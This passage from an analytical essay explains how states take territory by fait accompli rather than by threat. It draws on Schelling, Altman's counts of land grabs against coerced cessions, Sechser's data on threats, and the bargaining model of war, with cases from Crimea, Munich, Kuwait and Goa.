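# Taking gains by fait accompli instead of by threat, and whether a state leading in AI would do the same

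## What is a fait accompli, and how does it differ from a threat?

In international politics, a fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one state makes at another's expense, without its consent, in the hope that the loser will relent rather than escalate. Writers now most often cite Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine. In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia took over public buildings and blockaded Ukrainian bases on the peninsula, and by 18 March Russia had declared it Russian territory. In *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Colas (2022), a US Army officer, estimates that Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

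Russia moved into Crimea without first issuing an ultimatum, which left Ukraine to decide whether to start shooting. It could instead have massed an army on the border and threatened to invade unless the government in Kyiv signed Crimea over. Germany did roughly that in 1938, when Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, and got it without a battle.

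Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, uses a robbery to explain the difference between a fait accompli and a threat. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, imagines a criminal with a gun who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand the wallet and threaten to shoot, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. In 2014, Russia could have used brute force by defeating the Ukrainian army and dictating terms, or coercion by issuing an ultimatum. Instead, it took Crimea by fait accompli.

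### Brute force, coercion, and two sorts of threat

The distinction between taking what you want and making someone give it to you predates Altman's work. It comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who drew it in "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). The book still shapes how American strategists talk about force.

The challenger is the state that wants to change who holds what, and the defender is the state that would lose by the change. In using brute force, the challenger takes what it wants by defeating, disarming or destroying the defender. Success depends on whether the challenger is strong enough, and hardly at all on what the defender wants.

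Coercion is getting an adversary to act, or to hold back, by threatening harm. Its success depends almost entirely on what the adversary wants. The coercer has to know what the other side values, and the other side has to understand which behaviour will bring the harm and believe that complying will prevent it. A man who expects a robber to kill him either way has no reason to hand over his wallet. This is why Schelling wrote that brute force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve.

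The same violence can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling's example is the German offensive at Verdun in 1916. It was brute force if the Germans meant to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if they meant to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable, so that France would give up. Outsiders often have to guess at the purpose. They have the same problem identifying a fait accompli, which also depends on what the challenger intends.

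Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from acting, while compellence, a word Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, demands a change, such as giving up territory. In Schelling's example, a driver who blocks the road by parking across it has nothing more to do, and the other driver must decide whether to collide. But if the other driver wants to make the parked car move by threatening to hit it, he has to be going too fast to stop while the parked driver still has time to get out of the way.

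A state that deters can prepare its threat and wait as long as necessary, but a state that compels has to act first and set a deadline, because a demand without one can be put off indefinitely. It also has to say how far back the other side must move, and promise to stop there. Schelling thinks this promise is the difficult part. "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" only works if the other side believes that no demand for a second mile will follow, and the challenger can do little to prove that in advance. A state that deters by promising "stay where you are and I won't shoot" shows that it is keeping its promise every day it doesn't shoot.

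A Russian ultimatum over Crimea would have been compellence, with all of those difficulties attached.

### What makes a grab a fait accompli

The definition at the top of this section is close to Altman's own. Its parts do different jobs.

A fait accompli differs from compellence because the victim doesn't consent to the loss. A government that signs away a province under threat has still chosen to give it up, whereas Russia took Crimea without the Ukrainian government's agreement. The challenger therefore doesn't need a credible threat to make the gain, as Altman puts it, though credibility helps with keeping it afterwards.

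A fait accompli differs from brute force in intention, because the challenger means to avoid a war rather than win one. The challenger leaves the defender's army able to fight back and gambles that it won't. In *国際政治における既成事実化とは何か* ("What is a fait accompli in international politics?"), a research note from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Ugaki (宇垣, 2021) reads Altman's definition to mean that a fait accompli that turns into a war has failed. That seems to hold even if the challenger wins the war.

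A challenger that wants the defender to let the matter drop has to limit its aims, since it can't expect a country to accept being taken over entirely. Ugaki gives a more general reason to keep the gain small. When ordinary deterrence works, nothing changes hands and both sides end up at zero. When a challenger seizes something worth *x* and then deters the defender from taking it back, the challenger ends up at *x* and the defender at −*x*. The larger *x* is, the more the defender has to recover by fighting, and the harder it is to deter. People also tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size (a psychological finding known as prospect theory), which makes the defender even harder to deter.

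There is no fixed threshold for how small a gain must be to count as "limited". Crimea, where two million people live, was not a small loss. Whether a gain is limited depends on what the defender would go to war for, which a challenger can only estimate.

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, an article on how states expand in small steps, defines faits accomplis more broadly, as deliberate changes to the status quo without the adversary's prior consent. This definition covers a widened patrol route or new fortifications as well as an occupied province. It also covers outright conquest, and Maass adds limited scope as a separate condition when he discusses small steps. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing seizure with threats and with conquest.

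Some scholars include surprise, or at least speed, in the definition. In 1974, the American deterrence scholars Alexander George and Richard Smoke described a challenger who changes the situation before the defender has time to reinforce its commitment. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar, in Ugaki's summary, requires a change so quick that the target can't react at once. Altman says only that a fait accompli often exploits surprise.

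A fait accompli doesn't require surprise, though it often relies on it, because a defender with warning can put troops on the disputed ground, and the challenger then can't take it without attacking them. But a defender can also watch the whole thing happen and still have to choose at the end between accepting the loss and risking a war to reverse it. China built artificial islands in the Spratlys, a disputed group in the South China Sea, over many months and in full view of satellites. Any state willing to risk a clash had plenty of time to interfere. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, counts this land reclamation as a fait accompli alongside Crimea, and allows for both gradual and sudden ones. Surprise also doesn't distinguish a fait accompli from brute force, which can use it too. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 caught Stalin badly off guard, but Germany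 wasn't trying to avoid a war.

### The threat that comes afterwards

A robber who has grabbed a wallet still has his gun, and the victim knows it. Similarly, a state that has seized territory still has its armed forces, so grabbing and threatening are not entirely separate.

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing described the change in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), a study of crisis bargaining, in a line that Maass quotes: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". Before the seizure, Russia had to cross a line, but afterwards Ukraine would have had to attack Russian troops to restore what had existed a month earlier. Schelling had made a related point using the "last clear chance", a doctrine from accident law that blames a collision on whoever could still have avoided it at the end. He noted that in strategy the advantage often goes to the side that arranges the situation in its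 favour and leaves the last clear chance to the other. The political scientist Oran Young, whom Jackson quotes, called a fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

In Schelling's vocabulary, the challenger skips compellence and goes straight to deterrence. The defender, which had been deterring, now has to compel if it wants its territory back without a fight. Ugaki credits Henry Kissinger with seeing this as early as 1961, and treats the period after the seizure as coercive bargaining, with each side threatening to punish the other. Jackson also thinks a fait accompli can be coercive, though it need not be. He gives North Korea's small doses of violence as a coercive example, which he reads as attempts to wear down the credibility of the US-South Korean alliance, and Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a non-coercive one.

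Altman lists coercion and the fait accompli as separate methods, but his disagreement with Ugaki and Jackson is smaller than it looks. He is classifying how the challenger gets the gain, while they also look at how the challenger keeps it, so they can both be right about the same case. A fait accompli still differs from compellence because the challenger takes the territory rather than using a threat to obtain it. Once the challenger has the territory, it usually relies on a deterrent threat, spoken or unspoken, to keep it.

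### Kuwait, 1990

Altman classifies Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as brute force, although at first sight it looks like the largest fait accompli of all. Iraqi forces crossed the border on 2 August 1990 and overran the country in about two days, and Iraq went on to annex it. The invasion fits the definition of brute force because Iraq broke Kuwait's army, drove its government into exile and took everything, so no Kuwaiti government remained in the country to choose between relenting and escalating. Colas likewise treats it as one of the very few attempts since 1945 to absorb an entire state by force.

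The invasion of Kuwait looked different from Washington. Iraq took an oil-rich neighbour of Saudi Arabia that the United States cared about, but it did not attack American forces and had no means of disabling them. If Saddam Hussein expected the United States to complain but accept the invasion, it was a fait accompli towards the United States, because Iraq acted without American consent, imposed a loss that was limited from the American point of view, and hoped to avoid war with the one country able to reverse it. This depends on what he expected, since a leader who gave the American response little thought wasn't really betting on it. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out early in 1991.

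So the label depends on which two states are involved, and one operation can be brute force towards one country and a fait accompli towards another. Altman likewise describes Russia's seizure of Crimea as a bet on how NATO, the Western alliance, would respond, as well as Ukraine.

Ugaki would also include outsiders in the definition. He complains that scholars use one term for both the strategy and its intended result, and then disagree about whether Russia succeeded in Crimea. He says the result exists only once both the defender and the international community have acquiesced. Condemnation alone doesn't prevent that result, but measures that give the challenger a reason to return the territory do, at least while they last. He therefore puts Crimea in an intermediate category, because Western sanctions have obstructed the result without undoing it. This is a fair point about what should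 count as success, but a fait accompli differs from a threat in what the state attempts, and his definition doesn't change what Russia attempted.

### Why the idea stayed in the background

Cold War strategists already recognised the danger of faits accomplis. Ugaki recounts that Kissinger named Soviet ones among the main dangers the West had to prepare for. George and Smoke analysed them as one way deterrence fails, likely when the challenger thinks the defender's commitment is slight and the risks are controllable. John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) describes a similar military strategy, the limited-aims strategy, in which an attacker seizes a slice of territory before the defender has mobilised, then digs in and leaves the defender to face a war of attrition. But Mearsheimer was comparing plans for fighting a war, whereas the challenger in a fait accompli would prefer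 to avoid one.

These writers didn't put the tactic at the centre. Jackson, who had worked on the problem as a strategist at the Pentagon, reread the classics and found mostly passing references in books about coercion and crisis. In his doctoral dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman makes the stronger complaint that the field had misdescribed what states do in a crisis. He describes a contest in which one side sets red lines and the other looks for gaps in them, taking as much as it can without openly firing. The established view was that states signal resolve and gain ground by making credible compellent threats. Altman develops his account through the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which scholars usually describe as tests of nerve. He also finds that states since 1918 have gained territory by fait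 accompli far more often than by coerced cession. If this holds up, the field had built its theory around the rarer method.

Altman thinks that seeing every dispute as a test of resolve is also dangerous in practice. His example is from January 2017, when Rex Tillerson, about to become US Secretary of State, told senators that Washington would send China a clear signal to stop building islands in the South China Sea and would not allow China access to them. Altman would first ask how each side came to hold what it holds in the Spratlys, how well verbal demands have worked there, and which side has the better unilateral move still available.

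## How often have states gained territory by seizure rather than by threat?

Between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times but gained it through publicly declared threats only 13 times. These counts come from a new list of cases in Altman's (2017) research note, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, and are the main evidence for his criticism that the field had concentrated on the rarer method.

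Altman chose territory because he thought it was the best single issue for comparing seizure with threat. States have pursued land in both ways, and a change in who controls it usually leaves a clear record, which is less true of a change in trade policy, for example.

### What goes into the two columns

A land grab is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. This excludes cross-border raids, in which the attackers intend to leave, but includes seizures that later fail. Argentina's landing on the Falkland Islands in April 1982 counts, although British forces retook the islands about ten weeks later.

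A coerced cession is territory that a state hands over in response to an explicit threat of force. The count therefore excludes threats that the other side defies.

The big datasets on international conflict couldn't settle the question by themselves because researchers had compiled them for other purposes. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, had the same problem when he set out to study threats. The standard collection of militarised disputes has 1,881 entries for 1918 to 2001, and Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, could match only 124 of them to an explicit demand for change. The rest include airspace violations and border guards shooting at each other. An older list of threats mistakenly included faits accomplis. It recorded a Soviet threat in the Cuban missile crisis, although Soviet leaders had demanded nothing and hoped to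 finish the missile sites before the United States noticed. Altman drew on several existing datasets to build a list that separates seizures from threats.

He left out decolonisation, the formation of new states and the conquest of whole countries. An empire that withdraws from a colony isn't losing it to a neighbour that seized or demanded it. New states often fight over borders that nobody has settled, which makes it hard to say who lost what. He excluded conquests of whole countries because a fait accompli is by definition a limited gain.

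This last exclusion removes both seizures, such as Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, and some of the most complete successes ever achieved by threat. In March 1939, Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin and bullied him into signing away what remained of the Czech lands. In June 1940, Soviet ultimatums forced Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to admit the Red Army, and the Soviet Union annexed all three that summer. The count therefore compares seizure and threat only as ways of gaining a limited piece of territory. A count by area that included whole countries might look quite different.

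### The ratio under different counting rules

An open manuscript of the article, which includes the tables of cases, stops a year earlier than the published version and has slightly lower totals of 105 land grabs and twelve coerced cessions. It also lists how long the gains lasted and how many of the grabs were retaliatory, so readers can see how much the result depends on the counting rule.

| Counting rule | Land grabs | Coerced cessions | Grabs per cession |
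|---|---|---|---|
| Published article, 1918–2016 | 112 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Manuscript, 1918–2015 | 105 | 12 | 8.8 |
| Manuscript, without retaliatory land grabs | 77 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Manuscript, gains still held at the end of the dispute | 52 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Manuscript, gains held without interruption for ten years | 42 | 4 | 10.5 |

Counting only territory that the challenger still held at the end of the dispute halves the ratio of seizures to cessions, but it is still more than four to one. This is probably the fairest comparison, because a cession is counted only once a threat has worked, whereas a seizure is counted as soon as the troops are in place, even if the defender drives them out a month later. Challengers had lost the territory by the end of the dispute in just over half of the seizures and in none of the cessions.

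The ten-year rule raises the ratio again because eight of the twelve cessions fail it. Much of the land that changed hands under threat around 1940 changed hands again during or after the Second World War. Romania, for example, gave up Bessarabia to the Soviet Union in 1940, took it back in 1941 and lost it again in 1944. Under the rule, 40 per cent of grabs lasted and 33 per cent of cessions did, but this difference is too small to show that seizures are more durable, since one more lasting cession would have reversed the order. The rule also puts recent seizures at a disadvantage, as Russia had held Crimea for less than two years when the manuscript's data ended.

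The count also includes 28 retaliatory land grabs, in which a state that has just lost territory takes it back in a limited operation before the conflict becomes a war. Each of these states could have demanded the land back under threat but seized it instead, which is the behaviour that Altman is trying to measure. One could still argue for dropping these cases, since they restore an earlier position and don't create a new gain.

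If one excludes the retaliatory grabs and also counts only the gains that challengers still held at the end, grabs outnumber cessions by at least two to one. The totals don't show how many of the 28 retaliatory grabs are among the 52 that lasted. In the worst case for Altman's argument, all of them are, which leaves 24 grabs against twelve cessions. That seems unlikely, since every retaliatory grab would have to have succeeded.

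### Munich and the years around it

Nine of the manuscript's twelve cessions date from 1937 to 1940. The other 94 years it covers produced three.

The most famous transfer of those years is the Sudetenland, which had more than three million inhabitants and much of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. Britain and France didn't want to fight over it, and at Munich in September 1938 they agreed with Germany and Italy to give it to Hitler. The Czechoslovak government took no part in the conference. It would have faced Germany alone if it had refused, so it gave way, and German troops began to march in on 1 October.

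Czechoslovakia's other neighbours soon gained territory too. Poland sent an ultimatum over the district of Teschen as the Munich conference ended, and Czechoslovakia gave in within a day or so. Hungary received a strip of southern Slovakia in November. In March 1939 Lithuania surrendered the port of Memel to Germany. In the summer of 1940, after the fall of France, Romania lost Bessarabia and northern Bukovina to the Soviet Union after an ultimatum, northern Transylvania to Hungary, and southern Dobruja to Bulgaria, all in under three months.

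These events weren't independent. Poland and Hungary could press their claims because Germany had already stripped Czechoslovakia of its allies and defences, and Romania's neighbours all moved against it when no outside power was left to protect it. The nine cases are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. They are close to two episodes, the partitions of Czechoslovakia and Romania, plus a few other cases.

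A small state that defied Hitler or Stalin also risked disappearing altogether, so giving up a province could look like the safer choice. Czechoslovakia, however, gave up territory and disappeared anyway. In Sechser's data, which cover all kinds of demands and not only territorial ones, there were more threats from 1935 to 1939 than in any other five-year period, so some of the cluster may simply reflect the number of attempts.

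Munich nonetheless became the standard example of coercion over territory, and generations of politicians have cited it as a warning against giving in. If the manuscript's list is right, gaining territory by threat, as Germany did at Munich, had almost died out by 1945.

West Irian, the western half of New Guinea, is the manuscript's only cession after that year. The Netherlands kept it when Indonesia became independent in 1949, but Indonesia claimed it. In December 1961, President Sukarno called on Indonesians to liberate the territory and began mobilising. Over the following months, Indonesia sent in small parties of soldiers by sea and parachute. The Kennedy administration feared the dispute would push Indonesia towards the Soviet Union, so it pressed the Dutch to settle. In August 1962, the Dutch agreed to hand the territory to a temporary United Nations administration, which passed it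 to Indonesia in May 1963.

Even this isn't a clear case of a threat that worked. Indonesian soldiers were already in the territory when the Dutch gave way, and it's hard to say whether the Dutch were responding more to Indonesia or to the United States.

### How often do threats succeed?

The comparison so far covers only gains. A method could produce few gains because it seldom works or because states seldom try it, and these two explanations would suggest quite different things about what a future challenger is likely to do.

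Sechser's dataset is the best available source on how often threats succeed. It contains 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and backed the demand with a threat of force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser leaves out demands that follow a seizure. In 1996, for instance, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on Imia (Kardak in Turkish), a disputed Aegean islet, and warning each other to drop their claims. The other side could comply with such a warning by doing nothing, so he treats it as deterrence.

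A success rate of 41 per cent isn't bad, and the rate for sincere threats may be higher, because Sechser includes threats from leaders who may have meant to attack whatever the answer was. Some historians read the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003 this way. He keeps these cases because the target often can't tell at the time whether a threat is sincere, and because excluding them would mean using knowledge that nobody had during the crisis.

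The corresponding figure for land grabs is about 50 per cent, since 52 of 105 still held at the end of the dispute. That figure leaves out attempts in which troops never reached the territory. Because the two rates are close and measured differently, they give no good reason to call seizure the more reliable method.

States often try to gain territory by threat. Of Sechser's 210 episodes, 123 included a territorial demand, which is more than all the land grabs in Altman's longer period. At the average success rate, about fifty of those demands would have succeeded, but Altman found thirteen cessions.

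Part of the gap comes from definitions. Sechser classes a demand that an opponent withdraw its forces from a disputed area as territorial. This includes demands that an invader leave, such as the US demand that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990, and an invader that withdraws under threat hasn't ceded anything. About a third of his episodes also involve more than one kind of issue. Territorial demands may also fail more often than other demands, but he doesn't give a separate success rate for them. The two studies therefore can't show how much of the shortage of cessions is due to challengers not asking for territory and how much is due to defenders refusing.

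This weakens one popular reading of the 112 to 13 ratio, that leaders weighed a threat against a seizure and chose the seizure about nine times in ten. The ratio only shows how territory changed hands. In some disputes, leaders tried both. A challenger may demand a territory, be refused and then take it by force. Sechser records such outcomes separately, so they don't count as successful threats.

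### Stronger states did not make more successful threats

Sechser found that, contrary to what one would expect, powerful states got their way by threats less often than weak ones. Threats succeeded in 59 of the 163 episodes (36 per cent) in which the challenger spent more than its target on its armed forces, and in 28 of the 47 (60 per cent) in which it spent less. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded against targets without them in 6 of 33 episodes (18 per cent), compared with 46 per cent of all other episodes.

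These figures don't show that strength makes threats fail. A weak state has more to lose from a bluff, and presumably threatens a stronger one only when it has reason to expect success. A strong state can threaten on a whim, and it may demand more. Sechser also suggests that a target has more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger, because it fears a reputation for giving in. He presents all these figures as pairwise comparisons that don't control for other factors, and he acknowledges a 2009 finding by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

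Still, the figures give reason to doubt that a large military lead leads to successful demands. Visible preparation predicted success much better. Half of the threats made with a mobilisation or a show of force succeeded (81 of 162), compared with one in eight of those made without either (6 of 48).

Sechser compares his 41 per cent success rate with earlier studies of deterrence. Paul Huth found that threats to protect an ally succeeded about 59 per cent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found a rate of 50 per cent for such threats among great powers. Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. If the difference is real, it favours a state that seizes territory first, because that state then only has to deter others from retaking it.

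### What the count could have missed

Altman counts threats that a government declared in public. A strong state can often put pressure on others without declaring a threat. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office as US president, Donald Trump said that he wanted Greenland and declined to rule out using force to get it from Denmark. His remark put pressure on Denmark but wasn't an ultimatum, so it's hard to know whether a coder should count it as a threat.

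Cases where nobody makes an explicit threat are even harder to classify. In 2011, Tajikistan's parliament approved a border settlement that gave China about 1,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains, while China dropped a much larger claim. This may have been an ordinary compromise, but China's power may also have influenced the Tajik negotiators, and a list of explicit threats would not include that kind of influence.

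Sechser has a reasonable reply, at least about hinted threats. Deterrent threats often go unspoken because everyone understands that an invasion will meet resistance. A demand for change is harder to hint at because the target has to know exactly what it must do, such as which valley to give up. This argument is weaker where a territorial claim is decades old and both sides already know what the challenger wants.

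The published totals would be equal only if 99 cessions under threat had been overlooked, or 40 if one counts only gains that lasted to the end of the dispute. A few dozen quiet cessions in a century could conceivably have been missed, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the finding that seizure was more common.

Altman's count also leaves out size, so it supports a claim about how often each method produces a gain, but not about which has produced the bigger ones. A reef and the Sudetenland each count as one gain. Threats produced few cessions, but some were very large, while many seizures involved places that most people have never heard of. Seizure might lose much of its lead if gains were measured by population or area.

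### How conquest has changed since 1945

Seizures have become smaller. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that challengers before 1945 often started a war and then set out to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. They have also come to prefer targets that are less likely to provoke one, such as places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Attempts to conquer whole states have become rare, but attempts to take parts of them have remained far more common than earlier scholars recognised.

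Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, extends the record to 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026) reports that the book covers 175 attempts at conquest since 1918 and finds that the fait accompli has become the predominant method. The 175 don't replace the earlier count of 112, which includes only successful land grabs by fait accompli. They also exclude anything after 2024, such as the 2025 fighting between Thailand and Cambodia over their disputed border. To classify that fighting, a researcher would have to establish whether either army took new ground and meant to stay on it.

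In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the usual explanations, such as oil, farmland and ethnic kin, largely fail to account for the seizures of territory since 1945. In their account, those who seize territory often do it to be seen doing it. They trace many of these attempts to career incentives within armed forces, and also point to domestic politics and concern for image. If they are right, some challengers would have had little use for a successful threat, because gaining a province by treaty after a quiet warning would not have made any officer famous.

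This also limits how far one can generalise from the data, because seizures that ambitious officers or insecure leaders carried out for show are weaker evidence of what a cautious government would do to get something it badly needs.

### Is there a norm against conquest?

Most states have promised not to take each other's territory by force, in the Charter of the United Nations and in the founding agreements of several regional organisations. Many scholars think this norm of territorial integrity is the reason conquest declined. The best-known statement of this view is a 2001 article by the political scientist Mark Zacher. Studies in this tradition found that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and had almost stopped by the mid-1970s.

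Altman's 2020 article disputes both the history and the explanation. A norm against taking territory ought to discourage small seizures as well as large ones, since occupying an uninhabited island breaks the rule just as surely as occupying a province. But while aggression likely to start a war has declined, seizures of small, lightly populated and undefended places have not. Altman concludes that states have become warier of war, and that conquest changed as a result. If Altman is right, little else would deter a state from seizing territory once it feels sure nobody will fight.

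A defender of the norm could reply that rules usually deter serious violations more than petty ones. The survival of shoplifting doesn't show that the law against theft has no effect on bank robbery. A defender could also point out that the United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and has 193 now, so a steady number of small seizures would mean far fewer per state than in 1945.

The fear of war is also hard to separate from the norm, because the norm can make war likely. When Iraq annexed Kuwait, the principle that no state may absorb another helped the United States assemble a coalition, and the annexation did Iraq so much harm because of that coalition. Altman's evidence counts strongly against the idea that governments now regard taking territory as unthinkable, but less against the weaker claim that the norm influences how large a seizure has to be before other countries will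 fight over it.

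## Why would a state take territory rather than demand it?

States have seized territory far more often than they have gained it by threat, even though seizing it is wasteful. The challenger has to pay for ships and soldiers, it risks a war it doesn't want, and other governments may punish it afterwards. A defender that knew it was about to lose a province could hand over most of the province in advance, and both sides would save the expense. Most explanations for why states seize land anyway start from a general theory of why wars happen.

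### War as a failed bargain

The theory is the bargaining model of war, and its standard version comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon starts from the fact that fighting is costly and risky. Two states could agree beforehand on a division of land similar to the one they expect a war to produce, and keep what they would have spent on the war.

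Suppose two states dispute land worth 10, all of which the defender now holds. The challenger would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take all the land, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. The challenger can expect 6 − 2 = 4 from a war, and the defender 4 − 2 = 2. Any agreement that gives the challenger between 4 and 8 leaves both better off than fighting. The range is 4 wide because the two states would lose a total of 4 by fighting.

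Fearon asks why rational leaders would fail to agree on a deal within such a range, and finds essentially two reasons. One is private information. Each state knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does, and has a motive to exaggerate them. The other is a commitment problem, which arises when both sides would prefer a certain deal to war but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. A third reason people often give is that some things, such as a holy city, can't be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this is a commitment problem too. Two states could draw lots for the city, but the loser might fight anyway.

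In this model, a seizure that nobody resists is a tacit bargain. If the challenger moves troops into land worth 7, the defender still holds 3 and could expect only 2 from a war, so it does better not to fight. The two states end up inside the bargaining range, as they might have by negotiating.

The challenger also does unusually well in this sort of bargain. It can take almost 8 before the defender would rather fight. If the challenger's only alternative to accepting an offer were war, the defender would have to offer little more than 4. Hastey's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, describes this as a reversal of leverage. The defender can exploit the challenger's wish to avoid war when war is the only alternative to a deal, but a challenger that can simply take the land exploits the defender's wish to avoid war instead.

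That explains why a challenger would want the ability to seize land, but not why it would have to use it. Suppose the land is worth 10 in total, and the challenger can take 8 but loses 1 in the seizure, which leaves it with 7. A defender that saw this coming could offer 7 and keep 3 instead of 2, and the challenger would be no worse off. Seizures are therefore puzzling for the same reason wars are, because both sides could have done at least as well by agreement.

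### Why demands fail

In the 2017 article that counts seizures and cessions, Altman suggests four possible reasons why states don't reach that agreement. He offers them to explain a pattern he had already found, and all four fit the counts, so the counts alone aren't enough to tell which matters most.

One reason is that resolve is hard to signal. A leader who would fight for a province and one who wouldn't can send the same ultimatum, so the defender learns little from it. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that threats generally carry little weight without some show of force. Consistent with this, threats in Sechser's data succeeded much more often when accompanied by visible preparation.

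Military strength alone doesn't ensure that threats work. The US Army War College's *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car*, a plain-language guide to the bargaining model, says that nations with clear superiority in both might and resolve are more likely to get compromises from weaker ones. But Sechser found that threats from militarily stronger challengers succeeded less often than threats from weaker ones. One way to reconcile the two is that outsiders can observe a state's military strength but not its resolve.

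A seizure avoids the problem because it works whether or not the defender believed it was coming. It also sends a signal, since, as Hastey points out, a state that has spent money and reputation on taking land has shown that it cares about the land and has made leaving more embarrassing. Still, about half of the threats accompanied by a mobilisation or a show of force succeeded, so weak signals can't fully explain why cessions are rare.

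Altman's second reason is surprise. A challenger that makes a demand reveals to the defender what it wants and roughly when. In 1982 fewer than a hundred marines guarded the Falkland Islands, and British reinforcements were weeks away by sea. The Argentine junta brought its landing forward, partly because it feared British submarines were already on their way. If it had sent an ultimatum with a deadline of a few weeks, Britain could have put a submarine offshore before the deadline, as it had done during tensions in 1977.

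These two problems make each other worse. A challenger that wants its demand taken seriously has to display its forces, which makes the seizure harder if the defender refuses. It may also reveal military secrets. But the advantage of surprise can't explain slow seizures in plain view, such as China's island-building in the Spratlys.

The third reason is that a demand can look like a sign of weakness. A defender may wonder why a state that was willing and able to take the land would ask for it. Suppose there are 100 challengers, of whom 50 would seize the land if they had to and 50 would not. If 30 of the willing ones seize it without asking and everyone else makes a demand, defenders receive 70 demands, of which 50, or about 71 per cent, are bluffs. Defenders then doubt the sincere demands too, which gives more of the willing challengers a reason to seize the land without asking, and the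 share of bluffs rises further.

This argument assumes that challengers willing to seize land have little reason to ask for it first. Some do have a reason, because a treaty gives them a legal title that other governments will recognise, while a seizure may bring decades of sanctions and protest. But the defender can't easily distinguish a strong state that asks for this reason from a state that is bluffing.

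### The case for refusing and waiting

Altman's fourth reason is that a defender often does better to refuse and see what happens, even when it thinks the threat is probably sincere.

Suppose the land is worth 10 to the defender, which thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the challenger is bluffing. If the defender cedes the land, it loses 10 for certain. If it refuses, it loses the land only if the challenger isn't bluffing, so its average loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7, and it should refuse.

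A seizure may also do damage beyond the loss of the land, because soldiers may die or the challenger may take more than it originally asked for. If this extra harm is *c*, the defender's expected loss from refusing is 0.7 × (10 + *c*), which exceeds 10, the loss from giving in, only when *c* is more than about 4.3. So the defender should give in only if having the land taken would be at least 43 per cent worse than giving it away.

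If the land is worth *V* and the chance of a bluff is *b*, the extra harm *c* has to exceed *V* × *b* / (1 − *b*). This threshold rises quickly as bluffing becomes more likely.

| Chance that the challenger is bluffing | Average loss of land from refusing | Extra harm needed before ceding makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.71 (50 of 70 demands) | 2.9 | 25 |

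The last row uses the share of bluffers from the 100-challenger example. If asking for land makes a state look weak, a defender will hand the land over only if it fears something far worse than losing it.

Even these figures favor the challenger, because they assume that every attempted seizure succeeds. If half failed, as roughly half of land grabs did between 1918 and 2015, a defender facing the 0.3 chance of a bluff would lose 3.5 in land on average by refusing, and *c* would have to exceed about 9.3. Part of *c* would be the losses from fighting to get the land back. A defender that cedes may also lose more than the land, since ceding can encourage the challenger to make another demand.

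The calculation means that the better a state is at limited seizures, the less effective its threats to carry them out. The more cleanly it can take a piece of land, the less harm the defender suffers beyond losing the land, and the less reason the defender has to give it up beforehand. If the state threatens only to take the land, a defender that concedes accepts a certain loss now to avoid the same loss later, which might never happen.

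For a demand to work, the challenger has to threaten something much worse than seizing the territory. For Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Romania in 1940, *c* was enormous. This may help explain why so many of the cessions on Altman's list come from those years, though it has too few cessions to test the idea properly.

If the defender refuses a demand, the challenger must also choose between attacking a defender who is now on alert and backing down publicly. If it had seized the land first, the defender would have had to choose between fighting to retake it and accepting the loss.

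### Goa, 1961

A government may refuse to give up land it has almost no hope of keeping, as Portugal did with Goa. Portugal had ruled this enclave on India's west coast since 1510. From independence in 1947, India wanted Goa and Portugal's smaller Indian possessions. Portugal's dictator, António Salazar, maintained that Goa was a province, not a colony, and refused to discuss a transfer. India closed its legation in Lisbon in 1953 and later cut Goa off by land. By early December 1961 it was openly massing troops nearby.

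Portugal refused to leave Goa even though it had only a few thousand soldiers there, with outdated weapons, one old warship and no combat aircraft. India attacked on 18 December with a force many times larger, and the governor surrendered the next day, despite Salazar's orders to fight to the end. About 30 Portuguese and 22 Indians died.

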